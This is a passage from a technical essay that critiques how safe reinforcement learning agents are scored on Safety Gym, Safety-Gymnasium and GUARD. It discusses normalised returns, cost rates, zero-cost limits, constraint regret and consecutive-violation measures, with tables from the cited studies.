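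The paper also criticises the two older methods for needing thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. If a designer has to retune a method every time a reward changes size, passing the scaling test may reflect the designer's skill as much as the method. Multiplying the lowest reward by ten doesn't change the direction of an *LPPG-RL* update, because the condition on the higher objectives concerns only whether they improve or decline. But it does make the update ten times longer unless something else limits its size, and long steps make the neutral condition unsafe.

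Automated driving is a natural use for longer rankings. Engineers sometimes write the requirements for a vehicle as a *rulebook*, a set of driving rules with an order of priority. *LPPG-RL* gives the example of changing lanes, where avoiding collisions comes first, staying in lane second and regulating speed third. Li and Czarnecki applied a version of TLQ to urban driving in 2019. Tercan and Prabhu count this case study among the situations where TLQ worked, but add that Li and Czarnecki make no claim about other problems of the same type.

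Even in the three-rule example, an evaluator needs to test more than one conflict. A scenario where the car can gain speed by risking a collision doesn't show whether it would leave its lane to gain speed. Three rules make three pairs, and six make fifteen. Testing each pair separately is still not enough, because a weighted agent adds the lower objectives together. Suppose such an agent loses 10 points for a slightly higher collision risk, but gains 6 for better lane keeping and 6 for more speed. It refuses the risk for either gain alone, so it passes both pairwise tests, but it accepts the risk when one manoeuvre offers both gains. An agent with a strict ranking would refuse in all three cases.

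## Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium scores of the trained agent

A simulated robot with sensors and motors has too many possible policies to compute the exact shortfalls described in the previous section. Researchers instead train agents on a shared set of tasks and compare their average return and cost at the end of training. The two main sets are Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, an extension that Ji and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers still compare new methods on these tasks in 2026.

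### Robots, tasks and obstacles

The robot in the earlier examples, which drives to a series of goals among hazards, comes from one of Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. Each environment combines one of three robots with one of three tasks at one of two difficulty levels. The Point robot moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. In the Goal task the robot travels to marked positions, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a marked position.

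The robot has to avoid different things in different tasks. Hazards are areas of floor that the robot can enter but should not. Vases are fragile objects that it must not touch or shift, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it must stay clear of. In Button, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Level 2 environments contain more of these things than level 1 environments. Nine further environments, at level 0, contain none of them, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all.

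The simulator rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode, so an agent can't score well by memorising one safe route. However, the test layouts come from the same generator as the training layouts.

Ray and colleagues scored all 18 environments like the running example, with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25. They trained five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost; the Lagrangian versions of both; and CPO. They ran each algorithm three times per environment, for 10 million steps per run with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each one can do.

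### Ranking agents by the constraint first

Each training run ends with a return and a cost, so an evaluator needs a rule for comparing agents on both. Ray and colleagues propose a priority ordering with the cost limit as its threshold. Every agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it, however high its return. Between two agents that stay within the limit, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate (the average cost per step over all of training) and does at least as well on the other measure.

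Comparing algorithms across 18 environments also requires a common scale, since a typical return in one environment may be five times that in another. Ray and colleagues use PPO, which ignores cost, as the reference:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}$$

The normalised return $\bar{J}_r$ is the agent's return as a fraction of PPO's. The normalised violation $\bar{M}_c$ is the agent's excess over the limit as a fraction of PPO's excess, and is zero for any agent within the limit. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Averaged over all 18 environments, the scores were:

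| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

The table lists the algorithms by return, and the comparison rule nearly reverses that order. Both Lagrangian methods rank above the other three because they kept violations close to zero, which Ray and colleagues accept as approximately satisfying the constraint. CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method but went well over the limit. The rule doesn't rank CPO, PPO and TRPO against each other, because all three broke the constraint. It doesn't rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other either, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

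CPO's result surprised Ray and colleagues because Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than those in the earlier study.

The violation formula sets negative values to zero before averaging, so an agent can't make up for breaking the limit in one environment by staying well under it in another. But the same score can mean very different numbers of unsafe steps, depending on the environment. A violation of 0.593 means about 84 unsafe steps per episode where PPO averages 125, but about 37 where PPO averages 45. A violation as small as 0.02 may also be only noise, because a method that targets exactly 25 unsafe steps will land slightly above it in some runs, and the runs that land below don't cancel these out.

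A more serious problem is that the normalised return is measured against PPO's return, which comes partly from driving through hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.331 therefore doesn't mean that it earned a third of what a safe agent could earn. The relevant reference is the best return available within the limit, which nobody knows, but other agents give a rough lower bound. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 with a violation of only 0.014, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.348. PPO-Lagrangian therefore fell short by roughly 0.22 or more on its second objective in those environments.

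### What Safety-Gymnasium added

Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium after the software linking it to its physics simulator was no longer maintained. They added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and several kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns reward by travelling around a circle but must not cross the walls on either side. In the velocity tasks, a walking, hopping or swimming robot earns more reward by moving faster but must keep to a speed limit. Other tasks involve camera images, several agents controlling one body, or a pair of robotic hands that must pass a ball while keeping a finger joint within a permitted range. A companion library, SafePO, contains 16 training algorithms.

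Safety-Gymnasium (2023) adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from Safety Gym (2019), even on tasks with the same name.

Ji and colleagues divide an agent's average cost by the limit, so an agent passes if it scores 1.00 or less. With a limit of 25, a score of 1.50 means 37.5 unsafe steps per episode and 0.40 means 10. A score means the same thing in every environment. Unlike the formula of Ray and colleagues, it also shows how far below the limit an agent stayed.

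On six velocity tasks, PPO's average cost was about 30 times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45%. Much of the lost return is probably due to obeying a speed limit rather than to poor learning. On the ant's velocity task, seven of the eight constrained algorithms earned between 51% and 55% of PPO's return, which suggests that little more was possible within the speed limit, although the seven could share a weakness.

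In Ji and colleagues' results for the velocity tasks, 4 of the 48 combinations of algorithm and task exceed the cost limit of 1.00. They write that all their constrained algorithms stayed within the limit, but this is true only of the averages over the six tasks. The worst violation is by TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid robot, with a cost of 2.38, but low costs on the other tasks bring its average down to 0.98. The failure would be visible under Ray and colleagues' formula, which cuts off at zero, so low costs on some tasks can't offset a violation on another.

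Performance was less stable on the 20 navigation tasks, which include Goal, Button, Push and Circle. Ji and colleagues link this to the random layouts. PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on 14 of the 20 tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were each within it on 8. On Button with the racing car, all eight constrained algorithms exceeded the limit, and none earned more than 2% of PPO's return.

The navigation results also show a weakness in using PPO as the reference. On Push with the Point robot, RCPO, one of the constrained algorithms from the previous section, had 5.3 times PPO's return with a cost of 0.94. A constraint can only reduce the set of available policies, so an unconstrained agent should be able to get at least as high a return. PPO must have learned this task badly, and dividing by its low return inflates the ratio.

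### The same algorithm in different code

Two implementations of the same algorithm can score differently. To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues compared it with older code, including Safety Starter Agents, the collection that OpenAI released for Safety Gym. On Goal with the Point robot at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.50 in SafePO and 0.77 in Safety Starter Agents, so only the second passes. The second also had a higher normalised return, 0.66 against 0.47, so the difference isn't a trade-off between safety and return.

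On Button with the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian also failed in SafePO (1.32) and narrowly passed in Safety Starter Agents (0.96). CPO was more consistent, exceeding the limit on all four navigation tasks in all three codebases. The evidence that CPO breaks a limit of 25 on these tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that PPO-Lagrangian keeps it.

TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid velocity task shows how much can depend on the code:

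| Code | Normalised return | Cost divided by limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The first agent runs well but breaks the speed limit, the second earns almost no reward and has almost no cost, and the third runs nearly as well as the first within the limit. All three results come from the same published algorithm with the same limit. Someone who got only one of these results might conclude that the method can't enforce the constraint, that it is too cautious, or that it works.

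Ji and colleagues summarise the comparison by dividing average return by average cost. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in Safety Starter Agents, even though SafePO's version exceeded the limit on three of the ten tasks and the older version on two. A ratio lets extra return offset extra cost, which a priority ordering forbids. For example, an agent with a return of 1.0 and a cost of 1.5 scores 0.67, while an agent with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9 scores 0.56. Ray and colleagues' comparison rule would rank the second agent first.

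### Keeping the limit by doing nothing

An agent can stay within a cost limit because it has learned to avoid danger on the way to its goal, or because it makes no progress towards it. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a normalised violation of 0.021. CPO had a return of 0.552 and a violation of 1.065, slightly higher than PPO's, which ignores cost. The comparison rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian first, which is correct on the constraint alone, even though it achieved nothing on the second objective.

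PPO learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot, so the robot itself wasn't the obstacle. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe walking. A likely reason is that a robot moving clumsily early in training runs into hazards before it has learned that walking earns reward, so the rising multiplier penalises movement when the robot has little to gain from it.

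Many of the passes in Safety-Gymnasium look similar. On Goal with Doggo, two constrained algorithms had a return of 0.00 and a cost of 0.00. On Push with the racing car, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of zero and a return of −0.40, so it did worse at the task than a robot that earned nothing. One can get a rough idea of how much this matters by requiring an agent to earn at least 10% of PPO's return as well as keeping within the limit:

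| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Also earning at least 10% of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 8 |
| CPO | 8 | 7 |

PPO-Lagrangian's lead disappears. The 10% requirement is arbitrary, and a low return doesn't necessarily mean an agent is incapable, because some tasks may offer little return within the limit. Still, the first column alone would make PPO-Lagrangian look much better than the other two at respecting the constraint, even though much of the difference comes from tasks where it hardly did anything.

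An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by putting a trained Doggo in Safety Gym's level 0 environments, which have no hazards. This is the test from the previous section that removes the conflict between objectives. If the Doggo still doesn't reach any goals, its low cost elsewhere is little evidence of its priorities. If it starts reaching goals, the hazards were preventing it from doing so. The scores of Ray and colleagues can't replace this test because they come from environments with hazards.

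Even the agents that took few unsafe steps weren't always harmless. PPO-Lagrangian with Doggo had a small positive violation, so at least some runs ended above 25 unsafe steps per episode. The average return over all runs was about zero, which means the robot also made almost no progress on its task on average.

### One constraint for every kind of harm

Level 2 of the Goal task contains both hazards and vases, but an unsafe step adds 1 to the total cost whether it involves a hazard, a vase or both. A designer who thinks breaking a vase is worse than entering a hazard cannot express this in the benchmark score. The results of Ray and colleagues therefore test a single ordering with two levels, total cost above return. They give no evidence about whether an agent would respect a ranking among different kinds of harm, such as the ordering of collision, lane keeping and speed for an automated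 car.

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object at every step, so using a single total is a choice in the evaluation rather than a limitation of the software. A researcher could use the separate costs to rank avoiding gremlins above avoiding vases, then set up layouts where avoiding one means hitting the other. Separate limits for the two would improve on a single total, but they wouldn't specify which limit takes priority when the robot can't meet both.

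### Scores from 2025 and 2026 at the old limit

The scores from 2019 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, since newer algorithms have replaced many of those tested, but the limit of 25 is still in use. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it when testing its methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, and plots average return and average cost. As described in the first section, these averages can't distinguish an agent with a few unsafe steps in every episode from one with rare disasters.

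*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also uses a limit of 25. Many penalty methods do nothing until the agent has exceeded the limit, so the paper's algorithm, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below it. The bonus turns smoothly into a growing penalty above the limit. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the largest possible bonus, so a higher value encourages caution.

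Hazra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 on the velocity tasks but to 0.1 on the navigation tasks. They acknowledge that with the lower value the navigation policies frequently violated the constraint, though they earned much better returns, especially on Goal. Better returns don't make up for violations in an agent that is supposed to put the constraint first. Their charts show lower violations than the competing methods on the velocity tasks, where they chose the more cautious setting, so the results reflect the choice of $\alpha$ as well as the quality of the method.

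Some researchers also vary the limit. This is a better test than using a single value, because a method that happens to settle around 20 unsafe steps would pass at 25 without responding to the limit. Hazra and colleagues report that IP3O found policies within the constraint for a range of limits on Goal with Point and Car. *CSPO* (2026) makes a similar claim for its own algorithm on Goal with Point. It reports that return grew steadily and that cost quickly fell back under each stricter limit. In both cases, however, the agent is still allowed some unsafe steps.

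### A limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit is reasonable for battery use or wear but wrong wherever a violation means a crash or an injury. They add that a positive limit confuses what the designer wants with what makes training work. They estimate that the amount of violation an agent needs in order to learn is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks, so a common limit of 25 would mean different things on each.

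They therefore set the limit to zero and report two measures that the earlier benchmarks lack. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$:

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 if episode $i$ had no violation and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is thus the share of episodes without a violation. Safe reward is the average return over all episodes, with the return of any episode that had a violation set to zero.

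Established methods have trouble with a cost limit of zero. A Lagrangian method lowers its multiplier only when cost is below the limit, so with a limit of zero the multiplier never falls. When CPO finds no policy near the current one that meets the limit, it enters a recovery phase in which it reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores return.

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the damage with a two-decision problem. The agent can enter a second state, where one action earns a reward safely and the other may incur a cost. The best policy is to enter and choose the safe action. At first, the agent sometimes picks the risky action, so entering more often raises the expected cost. CPO never makes entering more likely than it was initially. If the agent starts by entering 30% of the time, it can therefore never earn more than 30% of the reward that the best policy collects in full without risk.

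Their own algorithm, also called SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost the agent can reach in one update from the current policy $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.75 in the main experiments. If the current cost is 40 and one update could bring it down to 32, the new policy's cost has to be 34 or less, and the algorithm tries to increase return within that limit. With $\beta = 1$ the method behaves like CPO.

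Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, this idealised update converges to the lowest attainable cost. When $\beta$ is below 1, it also converges to the highest return among the policies with that cost. This combination is the lexicographic optimum, so SB-TRPO is as much a strict-ranking method as a constrained one. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which approximates the update with a neural network and sampled data.

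The experiments compare it with ten other algorithms on five navigation tasks at level 2 and two velocity tasks. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps in each of five runs, and the scores are averages over the last 50 episodes. The results for Goal with the Point robot include the main patterns:

| Algorithm | Safety probability | Safe reward | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
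| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO (a variant of CPO) | 0.88 | −2.2 | −2.5 | 8.7 |

Four of the five agents would pass under the old limit of 25. One of them, SB-TRPO, has an average cost of 18 but had a violation in about 32% of its episodes. All of its cost comes from those episodes, so they average about 56 each, more than twice the old limit. TRPO-Lagrangian has nearly the same average cost but fewer episodes with violations, and those average about 81 each. Judged by average cost, the two agents are about equally safe, though an owner might well care about the difference between them.

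CPO and C-TRPO were the safest and had negative returns. On this task a robot loses reward by moving away from the goal, so a negative return means it did worse than standing still. Videos of the Car robot on the same task show policies from both algorithms staying out of the area where the goals and hazards are. Doggo had the same problem, but here it occurs in a robot that is easy to drive. In 2019 CPO broke the limit and earned high returns, but here it is among the most cautious methods. The two results don't contradict each other, because the limit, the code and the environment version have all changed, but they show that an algorithm's reputation for safety under one limit may not hold under another.

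Which agent in the table best respects the priority ordering depends on how strictly one reads the ordering. Ranking by safety probability first puts C-TRPO at the top and SB-TRPO fourth. Wagner and colleagues instead look for the best safety probability among methods with a positive safe reward, and the best safe reward among methods that are safe in at least half of episodes. These conditions sensibly exclude agents that do nothing, but they let a method rank first by giving up some safety for return. Safe reward allows the same trade, since an agent that earns 2 and is safe half the time scores the same as one that earns 1 and is always safe. When returns are negative, violations can even raise the safe reward, because the return of an unsafe episode is replaced with zero. CPO's average return of −1.5 becomes a safe reward of −1.3 for this reason.

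If the robot starts clear of every hazard, it could achieve zero cost on this task by standing still, so a strict ranking would require a safety probability of 1. None of the eleven algorithms reached this on the Goal and Push tasks. The highest value was 0.93, for CPO on Push with Car, with a negative return. SB-TRPO scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on these four tasks with a positive return on each. This was the best combination in the comparison, but at least one episode in five still had a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards before using such an agent.

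SB-TRPO did much better on the easier tasks. It completed 99% of episodes without a violation on Circle with Car, 98% on the swimmer's velocity task and virtually all on the hopper's. CPO was equally safe on the hopper, with a slightly higher return. It was also equally safe on Circle, but its safe reward was 0.96, against 7.5 for SB-TRPO, because its robot mostly moved back and forth near the centre.

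The scores also depend on how the algorithm estimates the value of actions, which has nothing to do with priorities. The main version of SB-TRPO uses completed episodes directly. On Goal with Point, a version that uses a second neural network instead had a much higher safe reward but a safety probability of 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the main version. Raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 brought the safety probability back to 0.69. A comparison at one fixed setting therefore may not show whether a method is better or only more cautious.

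Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for four of the competing algorithms. On the swimmer task, the share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 0.1% for CPO and from 97% to about 1% for C-TRPO. The agent gets more reward for swimming faster, which gives it a reason to use the whole allowance. A positive limit on average cost can therefore lead to a violation in nearly every episode, even when the agent satisfies the constraint as written.

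Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the higher limit made agents less safe without improving rewards much. Their figures for Circle with Car don't support this, since CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. On the swimmer task, safe reward can't be used to test the conclusion because it counts the return of every episode with a violation as zero, so an agent that breaks the limit in every episode scores zero however fast it swims.

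## Violation counts over the whole of training

Final scores leave out what the agent did during training. A robot that ends up avoiding all hazards may first have spent hundreds of thousands of steps in them. In a simulator those steps waste only computing time, but in a real building they can damage furniture or hurt people. Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, because it is hard to build good simulators of very complex systems or of people interacting with AI. They therefore score each training run on its whole history as well as on its final policy.

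Before 2019, Achiam and colleagues compared plots of average cost during training and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while other researchers counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favour counting over all of the agent's actual experience. Separate test episodes are not enough, because an agent often behaves more cautiously in them than when it is exploring.

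### Cost rate

Their measure is the cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of training steps}}$$

With costs of 0 or 1, this is the share of training steps that were unsafe. Multiplying it by the average episode length $T$ gives the average cost per training episode, so the average episode was within the limit if

$$\rho_c \, T \le d$$

In Safety Gym, $T$ is 1,000 and $d$ is 25, so the threshold for the cost rate is 0.025. A full training run at that rate still contains 250,000 unsafe steps with Point or Car and 2.5 million with Doggo.

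Ray and colleagues call their choice "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it: a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, the rate is easier to interpret than a raw total, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They warn, however, that a very long run can dilute a bad start. Suppose a robot is unsafe in 10% of its first million steps and 1% of the steps after that. If training stops after 2 million steps, the cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the threshold. If training continues to 10 million, the cost rate falls to 0.019 and the run passes, even though the robot has taken another 80,000 unsafe steps.

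The more debatable choice is to count all cost instead of only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. On that view, a robot that averages 5 unsafe steps per episode has trained more safely than one that averages 24, but a measure of excess cost would score both at zero because both are under the limit. Counting all cost fits a strict ranking better than a CMDP, in which an agent that uses its whole allowance still satisfies the constraint.

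### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Ray and colleagues also object that their own measure can give the same cost rate to a run whose cost swings widely and to a steady run, though the steady one is clearly preferable. The table compares four invented runs with a limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes. The signed excess is an episode's cost minus 25, and the positive excess is the same figure with negative values set to zero.

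| Run | Cost of each episode | Cost rate | Average signed excess | Average positive excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 0, 50, 0, 50, … | 0.025 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0.010 | −15 | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | −25 | 0 |

The alternating run breaks the limit in half of its episodes but has the same cost rate as the steady run. Only the positive excess differs between them. But the positive excess is the same for the clean run and the steady run, even though the steady run had 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

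Theorists know these two ways of adding up violations as weak and strong constraint regret. If $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $k$, then over $K$ episodes

$$\text{weak regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{strong regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

If each episode's cost equals its expected cost, the alternating run has a weak regret of zero and a strong regret of 125,000 after 10,000 episodes. When all episodes have the same length, $\rho_c T - d$ is the average signed excess, so the cost rate gives the same information as weak regret and allows the same cancellation.

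Lagrangian methods are particularly exposed to this problem, because each update adds the batch's average signed excess, times the learning rate $\eta$, to the multiplier $\lambda$. The floor at zero can only push $\lambda$ above the running sum of these additions, so if $\lambda$ starts at zero, the total signed excess so far is at most $\lambda / \eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a multiplier that has reached 1, that total is at most 100. But if the batch averages alternate between 50 and 0, $\lambda$ moves between 0.25 and 0 for as long as training lasts, even though every other batch exceeds the limit. A multiplier that stays small therefore shows that weak regret is small, but it does not limit strong regret.

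Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to the difference in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They proved stronger guarantees for methods that plan by linear programming than for Lagrangian-style methods, whose bounds let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Müller and colleagues showed in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that a Lagrangian-style method can also keep strong regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes if it includes a regularising term. These proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't carry over directly to robots controlled by neural networks.

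Strong regret can also miss violations, because it uses the expected cost of each policy. Policy B from the first section has an expected cost of 20, so an agent that followed it throughout training would have a strong regret of zero, despite its 1,000-step disasters in 2% of episodes. Averaging the positive excess of each recorded episode would instead give 19.5. But this measure also penalises ordinary chance variation. A policy that costs 20 in half of its episodes and 30 in the rest meets the limit exactly, yet its recorded positive excess averages 2.5. It helps to report both figures. A large strong regret shows that the policies broke the limit, while a large recorded excess with little strong regret suggests uneven results under policies that were acceptable on average.

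### Unbroken violations

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, point out that cost rate also doesn't reflect how unsafe steps are arranged within an episode. They compare a robot that stays in a forbidden zone for eight steps in a row with one that crosses its edge several times, for at most three steps each time. The two have similar total costs, but Eckel and colleagues regard the long stay as more harmful. They also regard it as less useful for learning, since the robot learns where the boundary is from brief crossings.

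Their measure is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It starts with a rollout $D$, the batch of episodes that an agent collects between updates. For each episode $\tau$ in the rollout, the evaluator finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, and divides it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. The rollout's score is the largest of these fractions:

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

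If a rollout has three 1,000-step episodes whose longest unsafe runs are 40, 120 and 10 steps, its score is 0.12. Eckel and colleagues divide training into thirds, keep the worst 10% of rollouts in each third and average their scores. An EMCC of 0.84 means that in the worst rollouts, the agent's longest unsafe run lasted an average of 84% of an episode.

They trained five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each and a limit of 25. The table gives results for four of them on SafetyPointCircle1, the Circle task with the Point robot. SAC-Lag combines a multiplier with soft actor-critic, which stores and reuses past experience. WCSAC is similar, but constrains the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

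| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final average cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 93 | 1.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 75 | 20 |
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13 | 36 |

WCSAC had a lower cost rate than SAC-Lag during training, but its EMCC was worse in every third of training, and the gap grew after the first third. The final returns suggest why. SAC-Lag earned a high return, so its robot was travelling around the circle and probably crossing the walls briefly on each lap. WCSAC earned almost nothing, which would fit a robot that drifted past a wall and stayed there. Neither agent respected the limit, so the choice of measure only determines which kind of failure counts as worse. CPO had the lowest cost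 rate of the four agents and was the only one whose final average was within the limit.

Comparisons between the other pairs need more care. WCSAC and SAC-Lag collect one episode per rollout, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collect 20 on this task. Because each rollout is scored by its worst episode, larger rollouts tend to score higher. Suppose two agents behave identically, and their longest unsafe run lasts half the episode in 1% of episodes and a tenth of the episode in the rest. If the first agent collects one episode per rollout, its worst 10% of rollouts average 0.14. If the second collects 20, about 18% of its rollouts contain an episode with the longer run, so its worst 10% all score 0.5. Eckel and colleagues use the low EMCC of SAC-Lag to argue that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously, but some of that difference may come from rollout size.

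A low EMCC can also come from an agent that ignores the constraint. Eckel and colleagues built a small task, Circle2D, in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the third of the task's four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.18 in the last two thirds of training, the lowest of the five algorithms, but a final average cost of 9. Nine consecutive steps out of 50 is 0.18, which fits their observation that the agent went straight through the zone. CPO had higher EMCC values on the same level, 0.37 and 0.30, but its final average cost was 4.94, just within the limit. Cost rate ranked the two correctly, at 0.21 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.12 for CPO. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading EMCC alongside the average cost curve, which stays above the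 limit for such an agent.

Dividing by episode length causes problems when episodes can end early. In the hopper task, the episode ends if the one-legged robot falls over. An agent that falls after ten steps, including nine consecutive unsafe ones, scores 0.9, while one that breaks the speed limit for 760 consecutive steps out of 1,000 scores 0.76. Eckel and colleagues defend the division because short episodes keep an agent's total cost low, which would otherwise make it look safe. This is a fair point, but someone worried about wear on the machine would probably prefer nine unsafe steps to 760.

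Training counts and final scores can also disagree. On SafetyPointGoal1, CPO had a cost rate of 0.01 over training, or about 10 unsafe steps per episode, but its final policies averaged 42.6 unsafe steps per test episode. The worse half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall figure, so the other half must have had none. Each final policy had only ten test episodes, and a few bad ones could account for the whole gap. A count over millions of training steps is much less sensitive to luck, but it describes a long series of policies instead of the one the designer will use.

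### Dividing by an agent that ignores cost

Benchmarks often report cost rate as a fraction of an unconstrained algorithm's. Safety Gym uses PPO as the reference, and the average fractions over all 18 environments were 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.646 for CPO. The two Lagrangian methods ended training with almost no violation, so their final scores don't reflect the earlier unsafe behaviour that brought their cost rates to about a quarter of PPO's.

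Like the normalised violations in the previous section, these fractions depend on how unsafe PPO was, so they don't show whether training stayed within the limit. A quarter of PPO's cost rate is below the threshold of 0.025 if PPO is unsafe in 8% of its steps, but twice the threshold if PPO is unsafe in 20%.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, apply the same idea to a larger benchmark with more kinds of robot, including drones and jointed arms:

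$$\text{normalised cost rate} = \frac{\rho_c \text{ of the algorithm}}{\rho_c \text{ of TRPO}}$$

A score of 1 means that the constraint made no difference to the total. Using a ratio allows averaging over tasks with very different amounts of danger. But Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, so any score above zero means that violations occurred.

The ratio can also hide an increase in violations when the task changes. Some of the GUARD tasks contain ordinary hazards, while others replace them with "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot. TRPO's own cost rose significantly with ghosts for every robot. A lower ratio of final cost to TRPO's therefore doesn't show that an agent became safer, but Zhao and colleagues use this ratio to report that most of the constrained algorithms learned safer behaviour in the harder setting. Suppose TRPO's cost goes from 50 to 200 and a constrained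 agent's from 25 to 60. The agent's normalised cost improves from 0.5 to 0.3, although it now has more than twice as many unsafe steps. The same can happen with cost rate. Zhao and colleagues also publish the unnormalised figures, which are the right ones for judging whether an agent became safer.

Differences in training schedule also complicate comparisons between types of algorithm. Two of the GUARD methods add a safety layer that corrects the policy's actions, and they spend the first third of training unconstrained to collect data for that layer. If TRPO's cost is roughly constant over training, such a method can't score below about 0.33 even if it never takes another unsafe step. Zhao and colleagues generally rank this group last on safety, behind Lagrangian methods and relatives of CPO, but for cost rate at least part of that result comes from the schedule. A designer who will train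 in the real world should count the unconstrained phase, but one who can run that phase in a simulator has good reason to look at the remaining two thirds separately. The results are also averages over only two runs.

### The last part of training

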